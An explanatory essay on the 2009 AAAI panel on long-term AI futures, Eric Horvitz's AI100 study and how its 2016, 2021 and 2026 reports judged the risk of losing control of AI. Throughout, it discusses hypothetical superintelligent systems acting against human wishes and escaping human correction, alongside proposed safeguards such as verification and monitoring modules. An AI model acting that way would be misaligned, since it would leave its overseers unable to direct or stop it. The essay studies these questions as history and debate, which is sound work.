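# Eric Horvitz on the 2009 AAAI Panel, the AI100 Study and AI Risk

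## What the 2009 AAAI panel was asked and what it reported

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft who later became its first chief scientific officer, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2007 to 2009. In 2008 he set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI, including the old worry that machines might one day escape human control. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009, and its co-chairs reported that summer that it was mostly sceptical of this worry. In 2014 Horvitz founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University, a long-running series of reports on AI and society, and presented it as a continuation of the panel. The panel can therefore be read either as senior researchers dismissing a danger or as their first step in studying it.

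One part of the worry is an intelligence explosion, a supposed runaway process in which people build a machine about as good as they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and each new machine does the same. The process might end in superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Another part is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This could happen without an intelligence explosion or superintelligence, since people could also lose control of a fairly limited system that nobody properly understands.

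A researcher who is "sceptical" about all this might be making any of four claims:

- A catastrophe is impossible.
- A catastrophe is unlikely.
- A catastrophe is not imminent.
- The possibility of a catastrophe is not worth studying.

These four claims are easy to separate. A person can think an intelligence explosion is certain but two centuries away, or put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred and still conclude that it deserves a great deal of research, roughly as engineers take unlikely bridge failures seriously. Almost all disputes about the panel depend on which of the four its members meant.

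### The brief and the people

In the terms of reference, which are still on its website, AAAI asked the panel to consider how and when AI might succeed, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control. It attributed those concerns in particular to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion", and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author who foresaw an AI "singularity". It also mentioned popular films and Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Finally, AAAI asked the panel to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain how autonomous systems behave.

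The panel's report was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". This wording is slanted toward skepticism, since it puts the myths first without a qualifier, calls the realities only "potential", and makes people's anxiety as much the subject as any danger. Still, the question allowed either answer, because AAAI would have had little reason to ask for policies against loss of control if it already thought that impossible.

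AAAI lists 25 members, counting Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. Four of them (Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, David Waltz and Alan Mackworth) had been president of AAAI before Horvitz, and others, among them Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, would hold the post later. This was the establishment of the field. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a post on their blog about artificial moral agents, remarked that nobody from the machine ethics community was at the event. Nor does the list include Good's or Vinge's intellectual heirs, the people who had been arguing for years that an explosion was a serious prospect. (Good himself died in April 2009.)

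The members split into three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on pace, concerns, control and guidelines, Milind Tambe the one on potentially disruptive advances, and Waltz the one on ethical and legal challenges. The panel held discussions by phone and email for several months from mid-2008, then met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's caption to the group photograph names 19 attendees. If the caption is complete, six members missed the meeting, including Grosz, who later chaired AI100's first standing committee, and Peter Stone, who later chaired its first study panel.

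The panel first presented its findings on 15 July 2009, in a one-hour public session that the co-chairs moderated at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), IJCAI's programme entry for the session, lists six members on the platform. They include Tambe and Waltz, who represented their subgroups, but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control. The written version followed in August.

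### The findings on pace, concerns and control

That written version is Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report of fewer than 2,000 words. It first reports that McAllester's subgroup thought the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical long-term outcomes and overlooked the more ordinary opportunities and problems of putting AI to use. The co-chairs applied "radical" both to utopians such as Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to a technological singularity, and to people who feared a robot uprising because of novels and films. This finding is about what people pay attention to and doesn't yet address how likely a catastrophe is.

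The panel's central result was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Their skepticism amounts to a judgment that these outcomes are unlikely. Horvitz and Selman gave no probability or date for them and did not call them impossible.

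The subgroup also suggested outreach to outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", which is the plainest form of the claim that catastrophe is unlikely. The outreach was to include the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" on the matter, teach people about the good AI could do, and shift attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But the interim report moves on to privacy without ever giving that rationale, a major omission in a document that was supposed to sort myths from realities.

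The panel did, however, make two recommendations for research, so it would be unfair to say it thought the subject was not worth studying. First, there was a "shared sense" that more work would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means establishing in advance what it can and cannot do. The recommendation applies to a hospital scheduling program as much as to a superintelligence, so it is not specifically about catastrophe. But it directly follows the sentence about loss of control, linked by "nevertheless", and the co-chairs evidently saw a connection.

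The other recommendation had narrower support and went further, proposing to study the catastrophic scenario itself. Some panelists, though the co-chairs did not write how many, wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish classes of accelerating intelligence. Horvitz and Selman wrote that such technical work would probably improve understanding of how likely these phenomena were, and of their nature, risks and outcomes. This recommendation conflicts somewhat with the advice on outreach, because the panel was in a weak position to assure the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely if the event still lacked a good definition and research was needed to find out how probable it was.

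The view that such developments were "not imminent" hardly appears in this part of the interim report, but panel members expressed it much more strongly in Pasadena. Campbell (2009), in *Smart machines* for New Scientist, reported that they unanimously agreed human-level AI was possible in principle, with estimates of its arrival ranging from 20 years (2029) to 1,000. Members also granted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines was theoretically possible, but most doubted it would happen in the foreseeable future because no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. The absence of such projects in 2009 is decent evidence that nothing would happen by 2012, but much weaker evidence about 2050.

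So the record contains no support for the first of the four claims and very little for the fourth, beyond the wish to turn attention elsewhere. The panel reported that catastrophe was unlikely, and its members supported this mostly by saying that it would not happen soon.

### Malware, liability and machines that seem to care

The other two subgroups dealt with problems members found easier to picture. Tambe's subgroup recommended more research on using AI to protect privacy, on collaboration between people and machines, and on smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control. It also wanted systems that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties.

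The panel's most striking warning was about deliberate misuse. Criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about individuals over a long period, reasons about them and then secretly acts at their expense. Campbell's article gives the example of a virus that monitors a smartphone owner's messages, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little guidance from the thieves. Most of the researchers thought they could build such a virus themselves. "If we could do it, they could," Mitchell said, referring to organised crime.

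Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but they called for work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The panel therefore believed that a danger could deserve funding before it appeared. It treated malware and loss of control differently because members found malware more plausible. Dietterich fairly summarized this ranking when he told the Pasadena audience, "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries."

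Waltz's subgroup discussed high-stakes decisions by autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, such as those about medical treatment and weapons targeting. It considered who is liable when such a system causes harm that no one foresaw. Members also discussed machines that display feelings they do not have, such as care for someone, and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

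### Why Asilomar

In 1975 more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers met at Asilomar to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genetic material into combinations not found in nature. The meeting became a model for scientists taking responsibility for their own work, and holding a panel on the risks of AI at the same site invites comparison with it.

Horvitz and Selman accepted the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting only in part. They wrote that they chose the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", though the symbolism also appealed to them. They saw both meetings as symbols of scientists' social responsibility, and they hoped for a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975. But "the symbolism stops there", they wrote. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments and urgently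 needed to deal with a sudden new power to alter genes. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its own practitioners found somewhat disappointing.

This is the clearest statement of "not imminent" in the interim report, and the co-chairs immediately qualified it. They pointed to an acceleration in real-world applications, some of them large, to growing reliance on automation, and to toolkits that were giving developers outside the research community access to sophisticated methods. Some panelists attributed the sense of urgency to non-experts, citing Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same title. On this view, the study was partly a response to public alarm, which helps explain why so much of the subgroup's advice concerned what to tell the public. Selman's later slides, in *Intelligence Explosion*, describe the Asilomar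 meeting as "modeled after" the one in 1975, but with the same lack of urgency.

### The headlines, the missing report and Vinge's reply

The panel's reassurance did not come through well in the press. On 25 July 2009, ten days after the Pasadena session, the New York Times published its story under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists first under media coverage. Most of these scientists had said that being outsmarted by machines was among the least of their worries. One computer scientist who knew several of the members complained in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the front-page article read a bit like bad science fiction. Two days after the Times story, Horvitz expressed a kind of worry about control to New Scientist, but not about an intelligence explosion. He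 said that the technologies could serve good and not so good ends, and warned that researchers were close to creating systems too complex and opaque for them to understand.

The interim report appeared in August, after these stories. It stressed that radical outcomes were unlikely, perhaps partly in response to the stories, though that emphasis also fits the panel's terms of reference.

A final report almost certainly never appeared, which leaves the interim summary as the panel's only report. Horvitz and Selman wrote in 2009 that the final report "has not yet been issued", and the sentence was unchanged when they reprinted the text in 2012 as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a chapter in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. A reprint can carry an outdated sentence, but in 2026 AAAI's page for the panel still links only to the co-chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena.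 AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), whose preface was signed by a committee that included Horvitz, also mentions just "a short written report" from the panel.

The 2012 chapter also includes replies from two outsiders, one of them Vinge, whose writings had helped prompt the panel. He especially agreed with two points. The first was that explicit AI research is only part of a much larger human effort, with demand for progress in computing and automation coming from almost every direction. The second was that better software and hardware for collaboration are important. He considered these, together with continued conversation about the issues, the most important measure for a good outcome.

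Neither point concerns the panel's scepticism about a singularity, which Vinge plainly did not share. He wrote of the singularity as an endeavour that more and more people would join, "mostly for happy reasons". He thought it was unlike climate change because avoiding disaster was only part of the subject and nobody needed to be a lone voice warning about it. Vinge and the panel therefore disagreed chiefly over whether a singularity was coming, and were not far apart on whether people should panic.

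The other commentator, the machine learning researcher Itamar Arel, was harsher. He saw in the report the disappointment of a field still waiting for its breakthrough. He argued that one might come fairly soon, perhaps from ideas in neuroscience, which he said had already led to deep learning. He warned that simply dismissing the scenarios could be a historic mistake. Arel's criticism overlooks the panel's two research recommendations, but it fits the panel's advice on public outreach much better.

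### Two chairs and twenty-five members

The interim report, written by Horvitz and Selman, only partly shows what the members thought. It summarises their views in phrases such as "overall skepticism", "a shared sense" and "some panelists", but records no vote and names no dissenter. "Overall" could cover 24 sceptics out of 25, or 15. The report also omits the range of 20 to 1,000 years that members announced in Pasadena, so someone who read only the report would not know how widely the panel disagreed about timing.

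The summary poorly describes the views of at least one member, McAllester, who chaired the subgroup in question. He told the Computational Complexity blogger in July 2009 that the singularity, in the sense of computers out-thinking humans, would definitely happen eventually and could come within a couple of decades, though he would not commit to a date. That is far from "low likelihood", at least for the singularity itself; whether he expected it to go badly is a separate question. The co-chairs' wording is still accurate if he was in a minority, but it doesn't indicate that the minority included the person who had led the discussion.

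Later slides from two members also suggest a split. Grosz's 2015 presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, included differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control among the panel's findings. Horvitz (2016), in a presentation also titled *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence". Both were looking back six years or more, and opinion in the field had changed in that time, so McAllester's remark from the summer of 2009 is better evidence of a split at the time.

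The interim report is good evidence only of what two well-informed chairs took to be the prevailing mood and what they were willing to publish in the panel's name. A full tally of the 25 members' views would have been more precise, but AAAI's leadership had selected those members, and nearly all of them worked in the field whose future was in question.

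## How Horvitz and others later explained the panel, and why he founded AI100

In 2014, five years after the interim report, Horvitz gave a second account of the panel in "Reflections and Framing", known as the framing memo. The memo explains why Stanford should study AI for a hundred years and suggests 18 topics to begin with. It opens with the AAAI panel, in which he said AI100 "has its roots". Horvitz and his wife, Mary, were paying for the study, and Grosz's 2015 slides call the text the donors' memo. He was therefore making the case for a project he had founded, which is relevant where his account differs from the one he and Selman published in 2009.

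### The memo against the interim report

| Subject | Interim report, 2009 | Framing memo, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the panel | Reflect on AI's effects on society and find "rough edges" | Consider opportunities, uncertainties, "rough edges" and the value of acting early |
| General mood | "Deep enthusiasm and optimism" | Optimism about the value of AI systems |
| Intelligence explosion, loss of control | "Overall skepticism" | No verdict; each subgroup "identified potential concerns" |
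| Talking to the public | Tell people that radical outcomes are unlikely | No mention of this advice |
| Verifying how systems behave | More research, to minimise unexpected outcomes | More research, with an explicit link to loss of control |
| Research on the intelligence explosion | "Some panelists" wanted it | A topic for the whole study |

The 2009 and 2014 accounts of the panel's purpose largely agree. Horvitz and Selman used the phrase "rough edges" twice in 2009, once about the work of the whole panel, so it was not a euphemism added later. But Horvitz left out the emphasis on fear in 2014. AAAI had asked for a "review and response" to concerns about loss of control, which the memo described as a general request to think about "potential concerns".

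The memo's omission of the panel's scepticism is more serious. Someone who read only the memo would learn that one team explored "more speculative long-term outcomes" and that every team found matters worth studying. Both statements are true, but that team mainly concluded that the outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz credited the 2009 panel by name under three of his 18 topics: liability law, criminal uses of AI, and the safety of autonomous systems. He did not mention it under loss of control, although one of its subgroups had worked on the subject.

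Horvitz may have had an innocent reason for leaving out the previous answer. The memo was supposed to set questions for future panels, and giving them that answer would have prejudged their work. Leaving it out was also convenient, because it would have been awkward to introduce a century of further study by saying that experts had already looked at the issue and were mostly unworried.

Some of the advice about reassurance survived in a different form. In 2014, under "Communication, understanding, and outreach", Horvitz asked how anxiety about loss of control might slow or shut down important AI research. He described this anxiety as one "that some consider premature or erroneous", attributing to "some" roughly the view that the panel had reportedly held in 2009.

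### The case for a hundred years

Horvitz's main argument for AI100 was that the panel had raised many questions that "would not be easy to address in a single setting". He wanted a program with a "long gaze into the future" and an archive that each new group could build on. AI100 now puts the argument more strongly on its website, saying the questions "proved too large to settle in a single study". The argument is reasonable, because one of the memo's questions is how well people have predicted AI's progress in the past, and a panel that meets once can't check its own forecasts.

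A five-year cycle is slow for this field, however, and the organisers soon had trouble with timing. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) recalled that the organisers had expected to have several years to shape the project. Within a few months, AI was entering daily life and drawing so much public scrutiny that the standing committee had to compress the schedule. As a result, the first study panel was less diverse in geography and field than the organisers wanted. In 2017 AI100 added the AI Index, a yearly report that tracks activity and technical progress between the big studies.

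Horvitz thought a university would be "the most stable and nurturing host" for the study. He took the proposal to Stanford, his alma mater, in early 2014, and Stanford accepted it that June. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015), he approached the university's president, John Hennessy, whom he knew as a fellow computer scientist. The endowment should fund the study for as long as the university exists, so in principle the study does not depend on AI staying fashionable.

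Horvitz also wanted the study to cover more than AI's dangers. He argued that promising prototypes already existed in healthcare, education and transportation, and that slow adoption meant lost money and lives. He expected such delays and missed opportunities to "continue to outweigh" the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

That prediction is the part of the memo closest to the scepticism of 2009, and Horvitz gave no figures for it. Researchers can estimate how many patients die from errors that existing software would catch, but the expected harm from losing control of a superintelligence is an unknown probability multiplied by an enormous loss. If that loss is the end of humanity, even a low probability could outweigh years of delayed medicine. Horvitz's comparison is much easier to defend for concerns such as privacy, which he also had in mind.

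### How AI100 works

The standing committee, whose members rotate, runs AI100. Every five years it sets the terms of a study and recruits a study panel, which works for about a year, writes a report and presents it in public. The committee then takes the findings to governments, companies and other researchers. According to a fuller copy of the memo, which Horvitz posted through Microsoft, the committee can also call special studies between the regular ones. Stanford provides a faculty director and a public digital archive of reports and deliberations. Schaffhauser (2015) reported in *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* that Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and computer science, would guide the early work.

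The committee's control over the terms matters because Horvitz's list of topics is not binding. He told The Stanford Daily that the list was only part of an initial framing and that the topics might change. For the first study, the committee considered a general survey of AI, a close look at one technology, and a study of one application such as healthcare. It settled on asking what advances were likely over 15 years and how they would affect daily life in a typical North American city. A study panel could answer that thoroughly without discussing superintelligence.

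AI100 also included many of the same people. Four of the standing committee's first seven members had belonged to the AAAI panel: Horvitz, Grosz, Mackworth and Mitchell. Five of the 17 members of the first study panel had too, including its chair, Stone. The standing committee's current chair, Sheila McIlraith, was also at Asilomar. Horvitz was right to call AI100 a continuation as far as personnel go, but the overlap also meant that many of those who reconsidered the question at the start had considered it before.

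### The entry on loss of control

In his one-paragraph entry on loss of control, Horvitz alternated between what might happen and what people fear might happen.

Horvitz began by writing that some people have speculated that superintelligences might not act in accordance with human wishes and might threaten humanity. They could arrive through a fast "singularity" or through "a slow, insidious course of refinement", a route that the interim report did not discuss. He then asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" He also asked how they might come about, what people could do to make them less likely, and what research would help. He treated these as open questions and did not assume that the outcomes were improbable.

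The rest of the entry is mostly about public fear. Horvitz wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". He thought studies could reduce these anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by guiding efforts to make them less likely. In one of his open questions, he similarly asked how to lower the likelihood of the outcomes "and thus reduce these concerns". He left out the case where a study finds that the danger is real and hard to reduce, and people ought to become more worried.

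The proposed research can still be useful despite this motive. A doctor may order a scan mainly to calm a nervous patient, and the scan will still show a tumour if there is one. The motive matters more for how hard people look and whether they publish an alarming result.

The wording of the entry may also have changed. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) quoted its question about what research investments would help "to address the possibility of the rise of a dangerous superintelligence". In the copies now on the Stanford and Microsoft websites, the question is what research would help to address "concerns about" that rise, so it refers to people's worries rather than the possible event itself. Horvitz may have revised the memo after they copied it, or they may have worked from a draft.

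In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), who had both been members of the AAAI panel, called for deeper study of whether superintelligence or other routes could lead to even temporary losses of control. If researchers found a significant risk, they would have to develop safety practices to neutralise or minimise it. The paper said researchers should study such concerns through special efforts, and gave the AAAI panel and AI100 as examples. This is about as close as Horvitz came to stating that the panel existed to investigate loss of control.

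### Selman's account and a friendly citation

Selman was franker about the mood of 2009. In slides for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, he recalled a general sentiment that developments in AI "required careful study but no high urgency for immediate action". He added that warnings about risk had come from outside the field, and that panel members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This suggests that the panel was sceptical partly because of who gave the warnings.

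Selman then described how sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed five years later. His main explanation was that machine perception had finally started to work. Researchers had developed many planning and reasoning techniques that assumed something else would supply the perceptual input, and for decades nothing did so reliably. Selman said that even Stanley, the robot car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove around "blind". Once systems could see and hear, researchers could use the older techniques. He admitted that the field had not predicted the success of deep neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s.

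This counts against the panel's judgment, because its members' comfort had depended heavily on slow progress. Progress sped up only about five years later, for a reason they had not foreseen. Selman did not conclude that the panel had been wrong about an intelligence explosion, and he noted that researchers still had no consensus on what to do. He favoured building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate modules that monitor a running system. Provable limits follow directly from the panel's recommendation on verification.

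Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark called their paper "a natural continuation" of efforts such as the AAAI panel. Russell is co-author of the field's standard textbook, Dewey worked on superintelligence at Oxford, and Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute. The paper was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. But their reasoning was quite different from the panel's. They argued that even a low but non-negligible chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks justifies a modest investment in long-term safety research, just as homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire.

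Russell and colleagues quoted the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, followed by its research recommendations. But they replaced the panel's scepticism about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" with an ellipsis, even though their section is about control. They also left out the advice on reassuring the public. Their citation shows that people worried about AI could build on the panel's work by 2015, but it is poor evidence of the panel's purpose. Horvitz and Selman both gave feedback on the paper, so they probably had no great objection to this use of the panel's work.

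### To reassure or to inquire

In interviews at the launch of AI100, Horvitz kept to the language of the memo. He told The Stanford Daily in January 2015 that the panel consisted of three committees on AI's advances and their influence on society. He also said that "a number of things happened in the past five years" and that there were rough edges "we can be proactive about to make things go better". He says nothing in the article about the panel's scepticism.

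Horvitz seems never to have answered the panel's critics, such as Arel, point by point. In later accounts, he defends the panel only indirectly, by pointing to the work that grew out of it. That supports the panel's usefulness but doesn't show that its scepticism was right.

These recollections have changed over time, even on small points. In 2009 the co-chairs gave symbolism as only a secondary reason for choosing Asilomar, but *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) gives it as the sole reason. The preface to AI100's 2016 report describes a three-day meeting, while AAAI's photo caption gives two dates. More importantly, Grosz's slides and Horvitz's 2016 slides both list the value of repeating the exercise among the panel's findings, but the interim report does not. Members may well have said this at Asilomar, but it is also what the organisers of a repeat would be likely to remember.

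The accounts are also not independent of one another. Grosz and Stone, who apparently both missed the Asilomar meeting, wrote as leaders of the project that Horvitz had designed. They described the panel as "a largely field-internal reflection". That description fits badly with the panel's brief, which was to respond to public fears, and with the co-chairs' hope for a report that the public could read.

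Some of Horvitz's actions are hard to explain if he mainly wanted to reassure people. He and Selman never published the rationale for scientists' comfort, and they put on record that some panelists wanted research into the intelligence explosion. He also founded AI100, a successor meant to last a century, which reassurance didn't require. But an inquiry that took the danger seriously would probably have included someone who had been warning about it, and would have left the advice on outreach until after the research.

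The founding of AI100 is the best evidence for the second reading because, unlike a recollection, it took money and years of effort. But it is evidence about Horvitz in 2014, after the advances Selman described. The terms of reference are better evidence for 2008, since AAAI wrote them before there was any result to explain. They allowed either answer but leaned toward scepticism. Horvitz most likely wanted a genuine inquiry and expected it to be reassuring. Those aims would conflict only if the inquiry found bad news, and in 2009 the panel did not think it had found any.

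## What the AI100 reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026 said about danger

AI100 has published three reports, in September 2016, September 2021 and November 2026. Horvitz wrote none of them. He belonged to the first standing committee, which set the terms for the 2016 report and signed its preface, but the study panel produced the findings. The two groups evidently argued, since the 2016 report thanks Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees".

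| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study panel | 17 members, chaired by Peter Stone | 17 members, chaired by Michael Littman | 12 members, chaired by Michael Wooldridge |
| Chair of the standing committee | Barbara Grosz | Peter Stone | Sheila McIlraith |
| Terms | AI's effects on a typical North American city | 14 questions about AI and society | 12 standing questions and two "deep dives" |
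| Time horizon | Up to 2030 | Mostly the present | Changes since 2021 |
| Loss of control | No "imminent threat to humankind" | Becoming "more concerning" | Absent from the 12 main takeaways, though "science fiction" risks are "now emerging" |

Five of the 2016 authors had been on the AAAI panel: Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Tambe. In 2021 only one had, Craig Boutilier. Wooldridge had not been on the AAAI panel, and neither had the best-known people on his own panel, such as Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard textbook. A veteran of the AAAI panel was in charge of the questions each time, but newcomers increasingly wrote the answers, which makes the two later reports a more independent check on the AAAI panel's views than the first.

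### 2016: eight areas of city life

Stone's panel chose eight areas of daily life in a North American city to study: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. It looked back to 2000 and forward to 2030 in each. Grosz and Stone explained that the committee limited the study to North America because the panel did not have time to cover the great variety of cities elsewhere.

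The focus on cities also led the committee to exclude military uses of AI. It wrote in the preface that it did not mean to play down their importance, and Grosz and Stone expected later panels to cover them. Still, this was a large gap in a report that went on to reassure people about threats to humankind, because weapons are among the most obvious ways for AI to kill large numbers of people. Even the AAAI panel had discussed weapons targeting.

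The panel worked mostly through online brainstorming. Members drafted several sections in one day at a conference in February 2016, revised them over the following months, and met again in July to pick the main messages. This process suited a readable survey of self-driving cars and tutoring software, but not an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody had asked the panel to make.

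The panel nevertheless found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. This is the third of the four claims a sceptic might make, that catastrophe is not imminent, and the panel's reason supports only that claim.

Two pages later the panel went much further, writing that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". That comes close to claiming that a catastrophe is impossible, which the AAAI panel had never done. The AAAI panel's members had agreed in Pasadena that human-level AI was possible in principle. Stone's panel gave no argument for the new position, and its next sentence is about safer driving and helping children learn.

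Russell attacked this passage in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly taken the view that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and that they had done so during a period of very rapid progress. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He complained that the panel gave no evidence, and he suspected that its members were, in part, banding together to defend their field against what they saw as attacks.

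Russell is right about the missing evidence, but he probably took the sentence too seriously. It includes the word "probably" and is about a "race" of robots like those in films. A researcher could reject that picture and still think that a computer program might one day outthink everyone. The same 17 people also put their names to the more careful executive summary, which is only about an imminent threat. Most likely the panel had no settled view on whether superhuman AI was possible and let a loose sentence through, which is a fault in a report meant to replace fiction with facts.

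Looking back in 2018, a year before Russell's book, Grosz and Stone used somewhat different language. They wrote that generalized intelligence was "much further from realization" than specialised AI, which suggests that it was distant but not impossible, but they also wrote that "general purpose AI" was still science fiction. They explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic. Its finding that there was no cause for concern is therefore partly a result of that choice.

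The 2016 panel shared the AAAI panel's worry about public alarm. It argued that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe. That is possible, but slowing a dangerous technology can also give safety researchers time to catch up, and the panel did not compare the two effects.

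AI100's first panel called for more funding for research on fairness, security, privacy and AI's effects on society. That summary list does not include loss of control, although the AAAI panel, whose work AI100 was supposed to continue, had recommended research related to it.

### 2021: losing control, in one sentence

For the second report, the standing committee dropped the focus on a city and wrote a list of questions. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021) reported that AI had made a major leap from the laboratory into people's lives, which made it more urgent to understand the harm it could do. The panel included more people from outside computer science, among them the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the legal scholars Ifeoma Ajunwa and Gillian Hadfield.

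One of the 14 questions was about danger. AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (SQ stands for "standing question") opens with misuse, overuse and deliberate abuse. The panel then wrote that as AI systems become more capable and more deeply embedded in society's infrastructure, the implications of losing meaningful control over them "become more concerning".

In the next sentence, the panel described a remedy that researchers were pursuing, which was to rebuild the foundations of the field so that AI systems would depend less on explicit objectives, which people easily get wrong. A system that pursues an objective literally will also pursue whatever its designers forgot to rule out. The panel cited a progress report from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. It did not mention his complaint about the 2016 report, but it had incorporated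 his research programme, which was a better reply than defending the old sentence would have been.

The panel then left the subject and, after a sentence on machines that can spy and "even kill at scale", turned to "subtler dangers at present", which take up nearly all of the long answer. The first is techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can solve any problem, although it is only a tool. The panel's examples include automated welfare systems that wrongly shut out migrants and a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped in 2018 because it was biased against women. An audit of another hiring tool found that it favoured applicants named Jared who had played lacrosse at high school.

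The panel also warned about courts that mistake a statistical estimate of someone's future crimes for a fact. Predictive policing software could send officers disproportionately to poorer and less white neighbourhoods. The panel feared that fake videos and automated accounts would undermine any shared sense of what is true, which would benefit criminals, hostile states and ordinary interest groups.

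The most instructive example is an algorithm from Optum, a health services company, that picked out patients who might benefit from extra care. Its designers kept race out of the data and had it use each patient's future cost to the health system as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But among patients with equal medical needs, care for Black patients cost $1,800 less a year on average, so the algorithm rated them as needing less help.

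The panel classed Optum's algorithm as a case of discrimination, but it is also a clear example of the wrongly specified objective from the opening paragraph. Its designers gave it the wrong goal, and it did what they asked. People could find this fault and correct it, whereas worries about loss of control arise when a system is too capable or too entrenched for people to do that. The panel's present-day dangers and its one sentence about control are therefore more closely connected than the layout of the answer suggests.

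According to the World Economic Forum (2021), the 2021 AI100 panel considered worries about superintelligent machines and mass unemployment premature, because both would require AI far more capable than anything then available. The panel's main concern was incompetent machines less intelligent than people, rather than malevolent machines more intelligent than people. This is consistent with growing concern about control, because people can lose control of a fairly stupid system if a hospital or an electricity grid depends on it.

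"Premature" is again a claim about timing. The 2021 panel was correct that the AI of its day could not do such things, but its sense of timing turned out to be poor. OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after its report. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), an announcement from the institute that administers the study, describes a talk in which Wooldridge was to revisit the panel's predictions and ask why insiders had underestimated how far researchers could get by scaling up the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models.

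### 2026: science fiction comes up again

Wooldridge's panel published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduced its 12 main takeaways. The tenth begins, "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and adds that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention, so the panel did not present the new risks as replacing the subjects of the 2021 report.

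Some of AI100's own contributors once saw these risks as science fiction. Stone's panel dismissed frightening portrayals of AI as "fictional" in 2016, and Grosz and Stone used the words "science fiction" for general-purpose AI in 2018. But *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Wooldridge as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools have gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". This contradicts one of the main premises of the 2016 report, that every application needed years of research and its own careful construction.

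The takeaway is vague about which risks are emerging, but another suggests that cybersecurity is a likely source. It describes cybersecurity as a major area for the abuse of AI, and also as one in which "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms", which could happen even if no criminal is using them. According to a third takeaway, military AI, which the committee had excluded in 2016, has gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts".

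None of the 12 takeaways from 2026 mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. The phrase "now emerging" is not a forecast of catastrophe, because a risk can emerge and stay small. But the 2026 takeaways also don't repeat the earlier reassurances. The headline in 2016 was that there was no cause for concern, and in 2021 it was that worries about superintelligence were premature.

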